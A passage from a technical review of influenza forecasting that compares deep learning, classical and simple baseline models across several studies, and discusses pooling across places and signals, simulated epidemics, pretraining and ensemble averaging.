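*A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* reports a "clear superiority of all the deep learning models" for influenza A in the United States. The researchers compared six networks, including an LSTM, a GRU and a transformer, with exponential smoothing and a seasonal ARIMA model (here one that predicts month-to-month changes from its own past errors). They trained the models on monthly case counts from 2009 to 2022 (168 months) and tested them on the 12 months of 2023.

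The transformer's mean squared error was 0.0433 and ARIMA's was about 875 million. They differ almost entirely because the researchers scored the networks on counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the classical models on actual cases. Monthly counts ranged from 12 to 151,234. If the rescaling used that range, the transformer's root-mean-square error of 0.208 equals about 31,500 cases, slightly worse than ARIMA's 29,600.

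Theil's U, one of the reported measures, hardly depends on the units. It divides the root-mean-square error by the combined size of the forecasts and the outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The transformer scored 0.469 and ARIMA 0.466, while the other five networks scored between 0.477 and 0.551. Only exponential smoothing, at 0.787, did clearly worse than the networks.

Even the tie with ARIMA is doubtful, because some of the classical scores cannot be right. ARIMA's average absolute error equals its root-mean-square error, which can happen only if the forecast missed every month by the same amount. For exponential smoothing, the root-mean-square error is 8.7 times the average absolute error, but with 12 errors that ratio cannot exceed √12, or about 3.5. These results give no reason to prefer a transformer to ARIMA.

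Dang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, studied weekly ILI in Hubei province, China, from 2020 to 2023. They trained their models on the first 177 weeks and tested them on the last 32. The networks needed six weeks of input, which left 26 forecasts, all from the second half of 2023. The main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the test-period average.

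With past ILI as the only input, a network that combined convolutional and LSTM layers scored 0.762, a plain LSTM 0.729 and a seasonal ARIMA model −0.26. Dang and colleagues conclude that deep learning has a clear advantage, but a random forest, which averages many decision trees, also scored 0.762. ARIMA's score is suspiciously low for a series in which each week resembles the one before, probably because ARIMA forecast the whole test period from a single starting point, while the other models received the latest six weeks each time. The comparison does not include a last-value forecast, which would have been a fairer baseline.

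They then added data on weather, internet searches, travel and the strictness of COVID-19 rules. The best R² was 0.835, up from 0.729, from an LSTM that used everything except the COVID-19 rules. But the LSTM did worse on the other measures, with its average percentage error rising from 9.6% to 63.8% and its root-mean-square error from 0.37 to 0.45.

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so the two reported scores imply a variance:

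variance = (root-mean-square error)² / (1 − R²)

This gives a variance of 0.50 for the LSTM that used ILI alone and 1.23 for the one with extra data. Both models forecast the same series over the same weeks, so the variance should be the same. The scores must have been calculated on different scales or different weeks, so the higher R² is not evidence that the extra data helped. The random forest scored at most 0.670 with any combination of extra data, which is lower than its score with ILI alone.

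Dang and colleagues also used the winning LSTM to forecast the first 26 weeks of 2024. This is a cleaner test because they had by then already chosen the model from 32 combinations of method and inputs. R² was 0.77 and the average percentage error was 41%. The period covers only the decline from one winter peak and the quiet months after it, so it does not test whether the model can predict a rise.

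### A rolling test on seven winters

Lyu and colleagues replaced the usual single split with a rolling-origin test. They compared 11 networks that use information from neighbouring regions with three simpler models (DLinear, a first-order autoregression and the last-value rule). For influenza, they used US ILI data from 2010 to the end of 2019, which left about seven winters for testing. They reserved the last 20 weeks of each 100-week training window for validation, so they fitted each model to only 80 weeks at a time.

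One week ahead, neither the networks nor the two simple models had a lower error on ILI than the last-value rule. Four weeks ahead, some models did slightly better than the rule. Across all 11 datasets, nine of which concern COVID-19, each method beat the last-value rule less than half the time.

Even during outbreaks, almost no method beat the rule of repeating the last value. The networks should have had their best chance then, because the rule is bound to forecast too low. All the models strongly underpredicted outbreaks and slightly overpredicted the rest of the time. A constrained model can make this error too, so it is not in itself a sign of overfitting. A network trained on only one or two winters has few examples of rapid growth, and a forecast close to the average is a safe choice when the inputs are ambiguous.

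The results show that networks retrained on less than two years of data are a poor replacement for last week's value at the shortest horizon. They do not establish that the networks' earlier successes were artefacts of a single split, because the experiment does not score the same models under both a single split and the more realistic test. The short training window could also explain the networks' poor results. Eighty weeks contain one or two winters, whereas a single split of the same ILI record could give a network five or six.

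Lyu and colleagues also tried to improve the networks by adding knowledge about epidemics. They gave the networks the week of the year, left zeros and outliers out of the training error, or penalized forecasts that departed from equations for the spread of infection. These additions made models worse more often than better. The best combination for each model and dataset reduced errors by 9% on average, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the combinations based on their results.

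Finally, they had an AI agent spend 24 hours rewriting a simple network, using ILI as the development data. The agent tried more than 250 ways to use information from neighbouring states. The resulting model beat the last-value rule on six of the 11 datasets. The improvement came from better handling of time, and removing the information from neighbouring states often made the forecasts more accurate. The agent had tuned the model on the ILI data, so the ILI result is not a fair test, but the model's success on other diseases suggests that network design was part of the problem.

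### Benchmarks that mix influenza with other diseases

*EpiCastBench* covers 40 epidemic datasets, including two on influenza in the United States. One has 53 series over 521 weeks and the other has 10 series over 1,200 weeks. The researchers trained each network for 50 passes with default settings. The table gives errors for forecasts up to four weeks ahead, as multiples of the average weekly change in the training data.

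| Model | 521-week data | 1,200-week data |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| Random forest | 2.60 | 3.59 |
| Transformer | 2.46 | 3.55 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2.20 | 4.09 |
| LSTM | 3.47 | 7.49 |
| DLinear | 6.81 | 4.90 |
| Naive | 2.71 | 3.49 |

XGBoost was the best of the models trained only on these data, and its error was at most about half the LSTM's. Two networks pretrained on other time series beat it. DLinear, which had beaten the transformers on the 966-week file, lost to the transformer on both datasets, so a linear model isn't always a safe choice either.

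These influenza scores are weak evidence. Both records end on 20 September 2020, and the benchmark uses a fixed forecast origin. If the test weeks are the last ones in each record, the four-week test falls in late summer, during a pandemic that had almost eliminated influenza. Even the 12-week test would contain no influenza season.

The naive scores are also hard to believe. *EpiCastBench* describes the naive model as one that repeats the last observation, and reports that it had the highest typical error at every horizon, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found. In the Czech COVID-19 data, the naive forecast had a root-mean-square error of 217 cases over the last seven days, while a random forest's error was below 1. Repeating the last value could be that far off only if cases had collapsed overnight. The code therefore probably used a different naive model, so the poor naive scores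 do not show that networks beat last week's value.

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) cut long surveillance records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. These include 867 outbreaks of ILI from 15 seasons and 337 of influenza hospital admissions since 2020. The researchers compared nine networks with ARIMA and exponential smoothing on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They divided each forecast's WIS by the observed value to make large and small outbreaks comparable. The table gives the average score over all diseases.

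| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain network) | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| N-BEATS | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The plain network's score was less than half that of exponential smoothing for forecasts four weeks ahead. The LSTM was worse than both classical models for forecasts one week ahead. Exponential smoothing was the best model before an outbreak's peak, when a warning is most useful, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer was best after it.

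Influenza-like illness and influenza admissions make up only 11% of the outbreaks. Polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox and diphtheria make up 71%, mostly from records before 1980. All the models forecast influenza better than polio or smallpox, so the pooled averages mainly reflect diseases that are harder to forecast.

The networks also had far more data. Adiga and colleagues trained them on 60% of the outbreaks, or about 6,500, but fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing only to the current outbreak, sometimes with as little as eight weeks of data. They split the outbreaks at random instead of by date, which allows leakage. A network tested on the 2017–18 season in Ohio, for example, could have trained on the same season in Indiana, including weeks after the forecast origin. The benchmark shows that a network trained on thousands of outbreaks can beat a classical model fitted to one,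 but not that a network can learn to forecast influenza from a few seasons.

### When do deep models win?

The table compares the tests by their design. The last column covers only models trained on the disease series themselves, unless it states otherwise.

| Comparison | Winters tested | Refitting during the test | Last-value rule | Result for influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 4 | None | Yes | Linear models beat transformers at 24–60 weeks |
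| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Weekly | No | ARMA–GARCH best at one week, network best at 2–4 weeks in Beijing |
| *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* | Parts of 2 | None | No | Transformer and ARIMA about equal |
| Dang and colleagues | Start of 1 | None | No | Network and random forest equal on ILI alone |
| Lyu and colleagues | About 7 | Every 8 weeks | Yes | Last value best at one week, some models slightly better at four |
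| *EpiCastBench* | Probably none | None | In name | XGBoost beats LSTM and transformer |

The two studies that report a clear win for deep networks have the weakest tests. Each used a single train-test split, tested on a year of data or less, and left out the last-value rule. But a single split does not guarantee that a network wins. Zeng and colleagues also used one, as did the benchmark in which XGBoost came first. A weak competitor seems to matter more. In the Hubei study, the network clearly beat a seasonal ARIMA model that did worse than a constant forecast, but it did not clearly beat a random forest.

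The forecast horizon has a more consistent effect. Networks did better relative to simple models at four weeks than at one in Beijing, in the rolling test on US ILI and in the pooled outbreak data. This may be because next week's value is usually close to this week's, so a complex model has little to add and its extra variance makes its forecasts worse. Over four weeks, simple extrapolation continues growth past the peak, while a network trained directly on values four weeks ahead can learn that growth slows. But this may not require a deep model. Beijing's calendar model had the same advantage over ARMA–GARCH, and a gradient boosting model can also train directly on the four-week target.

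The amount of training data matters too, but these comparisons cannot isolate its effect because they also differ in their diseases, comparison models and scores. The networks had their most convincing lead over classical models in an experiment with data from thousands of outbreaks, and their worst results against the last-value rule when they were fitted to 80 weeks of data. Both results fit the variance argument.

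### Direct evidence of overfitting

A network can lose to a simple model for reasons other than overfitting. It may have been trained for too few passes, lacked a useful input or been tested on a season unlike any before. A clearer sign of overfitting is a test error that is far above the training error and falls when the model is more constrained.

Zhang and colleagues do not provide this evidence. They inferred a low risk of overfitting from test errors that varied little across their overlapping 52-week tests, but test errors can be consistently large. In the same cross-validation, the GAM had a negative R² in six of the eight places, including −7.7 in Chongqing. Their check did not detect this failure, which may have come from overfitting or from missing inputs.

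The influenza A comparison does report both errors. The table gives them for four of its networks.

| Network | Training MSE | Test MSE | Training Theil's U | Test Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.0065 | 0.0602 | 0.445 | 0.551 |
| GRU | 0.0044 | 0.0486 | 0.401 | 0.547 |
| LSTM | 0.0039 | 0.0545 | 0.300 | 0.482 |
| Transformer | 0.0028 | 0.0433 | 0.250 | 0.469 |

The transformer's mean squared error (MSE) was 15 times as large in the test year as in training. Part of that increase is due to higher case counts, which make the same percentage error produce a larger squared error. Theil's U largely corrects for this, but it still nearly doubled for the transformer. The validation errors that the researchers used for tuning did not indicate how large the test errors would be. The best validation errors of the five recurrent networks were between 0.0003 and 0.0009,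 but their test errors were all above 0.048.

This gap is real but does not prove overfitting. Of the six networks, the transformer fitted the training data most closely and also had the lowest test error. The test year also followed the largest epidemic in the record and came soon after influenza's post-pandemic return, so distribution shift could account for much of the increase in error. Knowing ARIMA's training error would help distinguish overfitting from distribution shift. If ARIMA's error rose just as sharply between training and test, excess flexibility would be an unlikely cause.

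On the Hubei data, using only past ILI, the convolutional LSTM fit the training data much more closely than the random forest did (a training loss of 0.0020, compared with 0.0156). But the two models were equally accurate on the test weeks.

When Dang and colleagues added more data sources to the same kind of network, its R² fell from 0.811 with search data to 0.539 with every source included. They name overfitting on a small training set as one possible reason. The networks had also grown, and the larger LSTM had two layers, of 128 and 64 units, with about 118,000 parameters for 171 training examples.

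A learning curve would be more informative than a single gap. To draw one, the modeller fits the same network to one, three, five and seven past seasons and scores each version on the same later winters. None of the comparisons above does this. *EpiCastBench* groups its datasets by length, but a short dengue record and a long influenza record differ in much more than length.

The US ILI data from before the pandemic are long enough for such an experiment. If a network is overfitting, its training error should rise and its test error fall as the modeller adds seasons. In the earlier example with 52 weekly averages, the gap between the two errors shrinks from 0.67σ² with three seasons to 0.20σ² with ten. If the test winters differ from all earlier ones, the gap should stay wide even as the modeller adds more old seasons. Running the same experiment with an autoregression and a gradient boosting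 model would show how many seasons a network needs to outperform them, if it ever does.

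## Can data from other places, signals or simulations make up for a short series?

An agency with only four comparable winters of hospital admissions can also train its model on data from other states, older signals such as ILI+, or simulated epidemics. In pooled training, the modeller fits one model to data from many places or signals together.

### Why pooling lowers variance

Suppose a modeller wants to know how much of this week's growth in admissions carries over into next week. Each state's own data give an estimate with variance v. The true value differs somewhat between states, with variance τ². The errors in any two states' estimates have correlation c, because the states went through the same winters. If the modeller averages the estimates from L states and uses that average everywhere, the expected squared error for one state is

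v × (c + (1 − c)/L) + τ² × (1 − 1/L)

The first term is the variance of the average, and the second is the cost of ignoring real differences between states. A state's own estimate has an expected squared error of v, so pooling is better whenever

τ² < v(1 − c)

Pooling data across places helps most when the record is short. Suppose the errors in 50 states' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and the true values vary between states with a variance of 0.2. If each state's own estimate has an error variance of 1 after a single season, pooling lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.71. After ten independent seasons, the error variance would be 0.1, and pooling would raise the expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.25. A flexible model can also pool partially, by learning a common pattern and departing from it where the data support a difference.

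Pooling works only if τ² is small, meaning that places and signals behave alike once the modeller has rescaled them. Rescaling can remove differences in size, such as those between California and Wyoming, but not differences in shape, for instance if admissions fall more slowly after a peak than clinic visits do.

Some evidence suggests that US regions behave alike. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* tested a transformer, PatchTST, on influenza-like illness in federal health regions that were not in the model's training data. Its mean squared error over one to four weeks was 0.449, compared with 0.439 when it forecast later weeks in regions it had trained on. But the training regions probably went through the same winters as the test regions, which would make this task easier than forecasting a new winter.

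### Fifty states, one winter

The correlation c limits how much a modeller can gain by adding states. Averaging over L states is worth only

1 / (c + (1 − c)/L)

independent ones. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, calculated how closely weekly admissions in different states moved together in 2023–24 and 2024–25. The average correlation between pairs of states was 0.833. At that value, 50 states are worth 1.2 independent ones.

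That figure is probably too pessimistic, because part of the correlation comes from the rise and fall that every state has every winter. The correlation between states' departures from a normal season matters more for learning how winters differ. But even if that correlation were only 0.5, the 50 states would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more states could never raise that above two.

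States differ enough for a model to learn about week-to-week changes from their data. In 2023–24, for example, Florida had exceptionally high admissions early in the season compared with its neighbours. Training on all states gives a model examples of epidemics growing from different levels and at different times relative to Christmas. To learn how one winter differs from another, the model needs data from more winters, and for admissions those data have to come from signals with longer records.

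### How Flusion pools its data

Flusion pools data across places and signals. In autumn 2023, the NHSN admissions data included only one typical season, so Ray and colleagues added past seasons of FluSurv-NET hospitalization rates and ILI+. They then trained two gradient boosting models on all three signals and all places together.

The modellers first put the series on a common scale. They converted admissions to rates per 100,000 people, then took the fourth root of every series to stop the busiest weeks from dominating. A rate of 16 becomes 2, for example, while a rate of 1 stays at 1. They then divided each series by its own 95th percentile and centred it on its mean. The models predict the change on this scale between the latest reported week and the target week.

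The main boosting model has 114 inputs. Of these, 71 identify the signal, the place and whether the place is a state, a region or the country. Another four give the population, the forecast horizon, the week of the season and the number of weeks before or after Christmas. The remaining 39 describe the recent level, slope and curvature of the series, using averages and fitted curves over the last two to six weeks.

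All 39 inputs come from the series being forecast, so a forecast for Ohio does not use this week's figures from Indiana. Pooling gives the model more examples to learn from without adding inputs. In contrast, the networks that Lyu and colleagues tested used current data from neighbouring regions.

The second boosting model, which Ray and colleagues added in December 2023, leaves out the inputs that measure the current level, because those inputs might be misleading in an unusually large or small season. The third model is a Bayesian autoregression on the last eight weeks, with a marker for the weeks around Christmas. It trains only on NHSN admissions. All places share its coefficients, because one past season in one state would probably not be enough to estimate them, but each place has its own noise variance. Flusion's forecast averages the three models' quantiles.

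The boosting models omit the off-season as well as the disrupted seasons of 2008–10 and 2020–22. Ray and colleagues used the boosting software's default settings, so they didn't have to set aside any seasons for tuning.

### What happened when Ray and colleagues removed data

Flusion had the lowest relative WIS of any FluSight entry in 2023–24. Ray and colleagues reran parts of it on the same season to find out why. The table gives some of the results.

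| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flusion (all three models) | As described above | 0.622 | 96.3% |
| Main boosting model | All signals, all places | 0.625 | 94.7% |
| Boosting without current level | All signals, all places | 0.698 | 94.4% |
| Main boosting model | All signals, each state separately | 0.780 | 89.1% |
| Autoregression | NHSN only, all places | 0.815 | 91.7% |
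| Main boosting model | NHSN only, all places | 0.857 | 83.8% |

Training the main boosting model separately for each state raised its WIS by 25%, and removing the two older signals raised it by 37%. Both changes also made its prediction intervals too narrow. Averaging three different models hardly improved on the main model alone.

The two models trained only on admissions provide some of the best evidence about overfitting. The flexible boosting model did worse than the autoregression with this little data, but much better than it when given a decade or so of other signals. This is consistent with the variance argument, although the NHSN-only boosting model may also have done worse because each fit used a random 70% of the seasons, and it had only one full season and part of another.

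The gain from pooling states is more surprising, given how closely their epidemics move together. Pooling may help partly because each state's series is noisy, especially in small states, and that noise is largely independent between states. The model also made little use of the inputs that identify individual places, except the one for Puerto Rico. This fits the assumption of shared dynamics, but the measure of use counts how often the trees split on an input, and a yes-or-no input offers few chances to split.

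Correcting the older signals for changes in testing did not help. A version trained on raw ILI and uncorrected FluSurv-NET rates had a relative WIS of 0.600, slightly better than the 0.625 of the corrected version. The difference is small enough to be chance, but perhaps levels don't need to be comparable across a decade when a model predicts changes over a few weeks. Leaving out the fourth-root transform made the model slightly worse (0.642).

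All these results come from one season, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, and that season suited Flusion. Two of its five most-used inputs were the week of the season and the distance from Christmas, and national admissions peaked in the last week of December. Flusion did worse where the season departed from the usual pattern. Many northern states had a second peak in late February or March, and Flusion typically predicted that admissions would keep falling after the first one.

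### Estimating the missing seasons

In autumn 2022, the national admissions record contained only two seasons, both distorted by COVID-19. Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate Influenza hospitalizations*, extended it by estimating admissions for ten earlier seasons. They used data from nine states with long records of both influenza-like illness (ILI) and influenza hospitalizations, plus combined figures to represent the country, to fit one linear regression that predicts the logarithm of hospitalizations from rescaled ILI. They then applied it to every state with ILI data, which covered every place they had to forecast except Florida and Puerto Rico.

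Removing the 2019–20 and 2020–21 seasons and moving the earlier dates forward by 104 weeks produced a continuous weekly series. Autoregressions require such a series, and Flusion's separate signals do not provide one.

The regression explained 52% of the variation in the data used to fit it. Predictions from a linear regression vary less than the real values, and here their standard deviation on the log scale is about 72% (√0.52) of the original. When Meyer and colleagues later compared estimated with actual admissions for 2022–23 and 2023–24, the timing was good but the estimated peaks were too low. A model trained on such data would have too few examples of severe winters.

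The estimated seasons still made a large difference to one standard autoregressive model, ARIMA, which Meyer and colleagues trained with and without them. The table gives ARIMA's root-mean-square error divided by that of the last-value rule.

| Season | Estimated seasons in training data | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | No | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
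| 2022–23 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2023–24 | No | 1.29 | 1.58 | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| 2023–24 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Without the estimated seasons, ARIMA was worse than repeating the last value, and by 2023–24 its four-week error was more than twice as large. Flusion's autoregression beat the baseline in 2023–24 even though it also used only the short record of real admissions. The main difference is probably that it shared its coefficients across places, while Meyer and colleagues fitted a separate ARIMA model to each.

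Their other autoregressive model, which forecasts all the states together and has a penalty on its coefficients, supports this explanation. In 2022–23, the estimated seasons reduced its relative error from 1.05 to 0.87 at four weeks, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 at three weeks. The two versions did not cover exactly the same places. Extra data seem to matter most when a model has no other constraints.

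Meyer and colleagues also submitted forecasts to FluSight in real time. In 2022–23, their combined forecast had errors 9–16% below those of the last-value rule. In 2023–24 they switched to gradient boosting, which they say they could train only because they had the estimated seasons. The table compares their combined forecast with Flusion's for that season, again relative to the last-value rule. It omits the first horizon because that outcome was already available when teams submitted, and some reported it instead of forecasting it.

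| Horizon | Meyer and colleagues | Flusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Flusion's lead may come from a weakness in the estimated series. A model trained on that series learns from the estimates, including their low peaks, as if they were real admissions. Flusion is trained on the recorded values of each signal and has an input that identifies the signal, so it can learn that ILI+ and admissions behave differently. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested both kinds of training data in the same model.

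### More history or a better current signal?

Delphi soon took up Flusion's approach. *Delphi Forecast Reports* (Delphi, 2025) describes adding past ILI+ and FluSurv-NET data to the training set of Delphi's own autoregression. The model is much simpler than Flusion's boosting models and uses only the latest value and the one from a week earlier. Adding older values gave no clear advantage. Delphi also pools data from all states and, like Ray and colleagues, got its best results with a fourth-root transform. Other scaling choices made no significant difference.

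For 2024–25, Delphi also built a version that used the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP), which collects data on emergency department visits. The NSSP record is short, so this version could not train on the older signals. It had current information that the other version lacked, but far fewer winters to train on.

The trade seems to have been worthwhile. Delphi found that the NSSP version's average WIS, adjusted for population, was about 10% better than that of its submitted forecasts. This comparison does not directly test history against current information, because the submitted forecasts blended several models. Delphi also warns that scores varied so much that a few large errors could change the averages. When it gave the NSSP version the final data instead of the first reports, the score improved by about 20%, so knowing the coming revisions would have helped even more.

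The 2024–25 season was larger and longer than the ones before it, and Delphi's models predicted the downturn far too early. Adding data from earlier seasons does not help with this if none of them resembles the new one.

### Training on simulated epidemics

Simulation can produce as many winters as a modeller wants, including kinds that have not happened yet. Lemaitre and Lessler used simulated winters to train Influpaint, which adapts the diffusion models that generate images. They represent each season as a picture with 52 weeks on one axis and 51 places (the states and the District of Columbia) on the other, and brightness shows influenza activity. During training, they add random noise to these pictures in up to 500 steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. The trained network can then generate a new season by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To forecast,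 they hold the weeks observed so far fixed and use the network to fill in the rest.

A network like this needs many pictures, but surveillance provided only 20, from 13 years of ILI data and seven of FluSurv-NET. Lemaitre and Lessler added 1,240 seasons simulated by mechanistic models, most of them from a project in which several teams project influenza under different scenarios. They compared four mixtures, repeating the real seasons as needed to reach each proportion. The table gives total WIS for forecasts of 2023–24 and 2024–25.

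| Training mixture | Different seasons | Total WIS | Compared with best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 | |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 | 9% worse |
| Real only | 20 | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 | 12% worse |

The 20 real seasons were slightly more useful than 1,240 simulated ones. A simulator can produce only the epidemics that its equations and settings allow, so errors in its assumptions affect every season it generates. Adding more simulations reduces the network's variance but not this bias. Classic epidemic models, for example, do not easily reproduce the mix of single-peaked and double-peaked seasons seen in recent years.

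The best mixture did better than either source alone, but the advantage depended on the proportions. The mixture with 70% real data included all the same simulated seasons but scored almost the same as real data alone. Each score comes from a single trained network, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

Lemaitre and Lessler also tried simpler ways to vary the training seasons: adding random noise, shifting them by a few weeks, and making them larger or smaller. These changes generally made the forecasts worse.

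In the retrospective test, Influpaint's total WIS was 6% lower than that of CDC's ensemble in 2023–24 and 19% lower in 2024–25. These figures overstate Influpaint's advantage for two reasons. Influpaint started from final data, while the ensemble's teams had only first reports. Lemaitre and Lessler also compared many versions of the model on the same two seasons. The training set excluded data from both seasons, but some of its simulations were made for 2024–25, and the modellers could have adjusted them to the winter of 2023–24.

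Real-time results were less consistent. The version submitted in 2023–24 had a relative WIS of 1.10, worse than the baseline. In 2024–25 a later version reached 0.71, but its 90% intervals contained only 53% of outcomes. A hospital that planned for the top of those intervals would have been underprepared far more often than the forecast implied.

Other researchers train a network only on simulations, then apply it to real diseases. *Reservoir* (2026) describes a large simulated dataset and its main use so far, a forecasting model called Mantis that was trained only on that dataset. Mantis doesn't need to be fitted to a particular disease, and public health agencies in several countries use it to follow outbreaks. Their use of it shows that Mantis is practical, but isn't evidence that it forecasts influenza accurately.

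Modellers know the true course of a simulated epidemic, which no surveillance system can give them for a real one. *Reservoir* records quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the real number of infections, so a network can learn to estimate them from reported cases. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) also simulates many diseases, to teach a network patterns that it can recombine for a new outbreak. Both approaches depend on the simulated range including something close to the next real epidemic.

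### Pretraining on other time series

A model can also learn from series that have nothing to do with disease. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, published in June 2026, compares 17 deep models on about 20 years of weekly ILI data from the ten federal health regions, ending in early 2025. The researchers trained the models on the earlier part of the record and forecast one to four weeks ahead in the later part. They pretrained some models on influenza admissions, COVID-19 deaths, road traffic in California or M4, a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields. The table gives mean squared errors.

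| Model | Pretraining | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | None | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST | Traffic | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
| PatchTST | COVID-19 deaths | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.419 |
| PatchTST | M4 | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
| PatchTST | Influenza admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| LSTM | None | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| Chronos (best version) | Many time series | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
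| TimeLLM | Text | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA | None | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

Pretraining lowered PatchTST's average error by 4–6%, with most of the absolute gain in forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Pretraining on traffic data helped almost as much as pretraining on COVID-19 deaths, so much of the benefit probably has little to do with epidemics. Pretraining may simply give the network a sensible starting point, so that it needs less influenza data. Refitting PatchTST every ten weeks instead of every 200 lowered the error from 0.439 to 0.422, the same improvement as pretraining on traffic data.

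The researchers' own system, which combines several pretrained forecasters, had the lowest average error, 0.382. ARIMA, the only classical model in this comparison, had the highest, mainly because its errors grew quickly after the first week.

The two methods based on language models performed worse than the others. TimeLLM converts stretches of numbers into inputs for the language model GPT-2, while Chronos turns each value into one of a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next symbol. The researchers argue that these conversions lose the small differences in level and slope that matter in an epidemic.

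Chronos may also have done poorly at four weeks because it was not trained on ILI. In a separate one-week test, again without such training, its error was 0.151, not far from the 0.127 of a PatchTST model trained on ILI. Chronos also forecasts one week at a time and feeds its predictions back in, but this probably explains little of the gap. An LSTM that worked the same way had a four-week error of 0.829, compared with 0.735 for an LSTM that forecast all four weeks at once. TimeLLM was trained on ILI, so a lack of such training does not explain its poor result.

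### How much do extra seasons help?

The same study also tested, on a small scale, how the length of the training series affects accuracy, which most comparisons do not do. The researchers trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) on either three or 20 years of ILI data and tested it on the last six months of the record. They also pretrained some models on influenza admissions. The table gives mean squared errors, which are not comparable with those above because the test weeks differ.

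| Model | ILI history | Pretrained on admissions | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 years | No | 0.077 | 1.036 | 0.583 |
| TFT | 20 years | No | 0.099 | 0.746 | 0.428 |
| TFT | 20 years | Yes | 0.075 | 0.586 | 0.346 |
| PatchTST | 20 years | No | 0.055 | 0.596 | 0.363 |
| PatchTST | 20 years | Yes | 0.056 | 0.504 | 0.315 |

The longer history cut the TFT's four-week error by 28% but made its one-week forecasts worse. One would expect this if extra winters help mainly by adding peaks, since even three years contain plenty of week-to-week changes. The test covers a single season, so the exact percentages may not hold in others.

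Among the models trained only on about three years of admissions, an LSTM with just a few units had the lowest average error, 0.00262 on a rescaled series. A larger LSTM had an error of 0.00329, and PatchTST, which was among the best models on 20 years of ILI data, had 0.00361. Adding ILI data lowered the larger LSTM's error to 0.00269, nearly as large an improvement as switching to the smaller LSTM without ILI data.

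### Has the model already seen the test?

Pretraining on admissions may have inflated some of these results. The admissions data cover roughly the last three seasons, and the ILI test weeks also come from the end of the record. Unless pretraining stopped before the first test week, the network could have learned from admissions when each test epidemic rose and fell. Traffic data don't contain this information, so the smaller gain from traffic is the safer estimate of pretraining's benefit.

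This kind of leakage is harder to check for in large general models. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five pretrained models on diseases including influenza, RSV and dengue, and found that they beat established models when data were limited or irregular. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests a newer Chronos model on European ILI and other respiratory infections, without training it on those series. It compares the model with the ensemble from RespiCast, Europe's counterpart to FluSight, and concludes that general models can complement specialized ones.

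A model applied "without training on those series" was not deliberately fitted to them, but its training data could still have included the same winter in another country. The only sure way to avoid this overlap is to test the model on weeks after its training data end. For a model released in 2026, those weeks do not yet include a complete winter.

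## Does it help to learn ensemble weights from past accuracy?

Forecasters can also reduce variance without more data by combining several models' forecasts into an ensemble. CDC's FluSight ensemble counts every submitted model equally and takes the median of their forecasts at each quantile level. A trained ensemble gives more weight to the models that have been most accurate so far. But forecasters estimate those weights from past forecasts, so the weights can overfit a short record like any other parameters.

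### Why averaging helps

Suppose M models make unbiased forecasts, each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average error then has variance

(Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The variance of an averaged forecast has the same form as the variance term for pooling states, and correlation limits the benefit in the same way. If errors were uncorrelated, averaging 28 models would cut the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 81%. But real models share data and methods, so their errors are correlated. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases. At that correlation, averaging five models cuts the typical error by 18% and averaging 28 cuts it by 22%. The reduction cannot exceed 23%, however many models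 are averaged. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the models share.

Dudley and Eisenberg point out that the COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model. That is a harsh standard, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. The ensemble's error was 34% below the baseline's, compared with 13% for the median model. FluSight's ensemble has a similar record. Mathis and colleagues found that it ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

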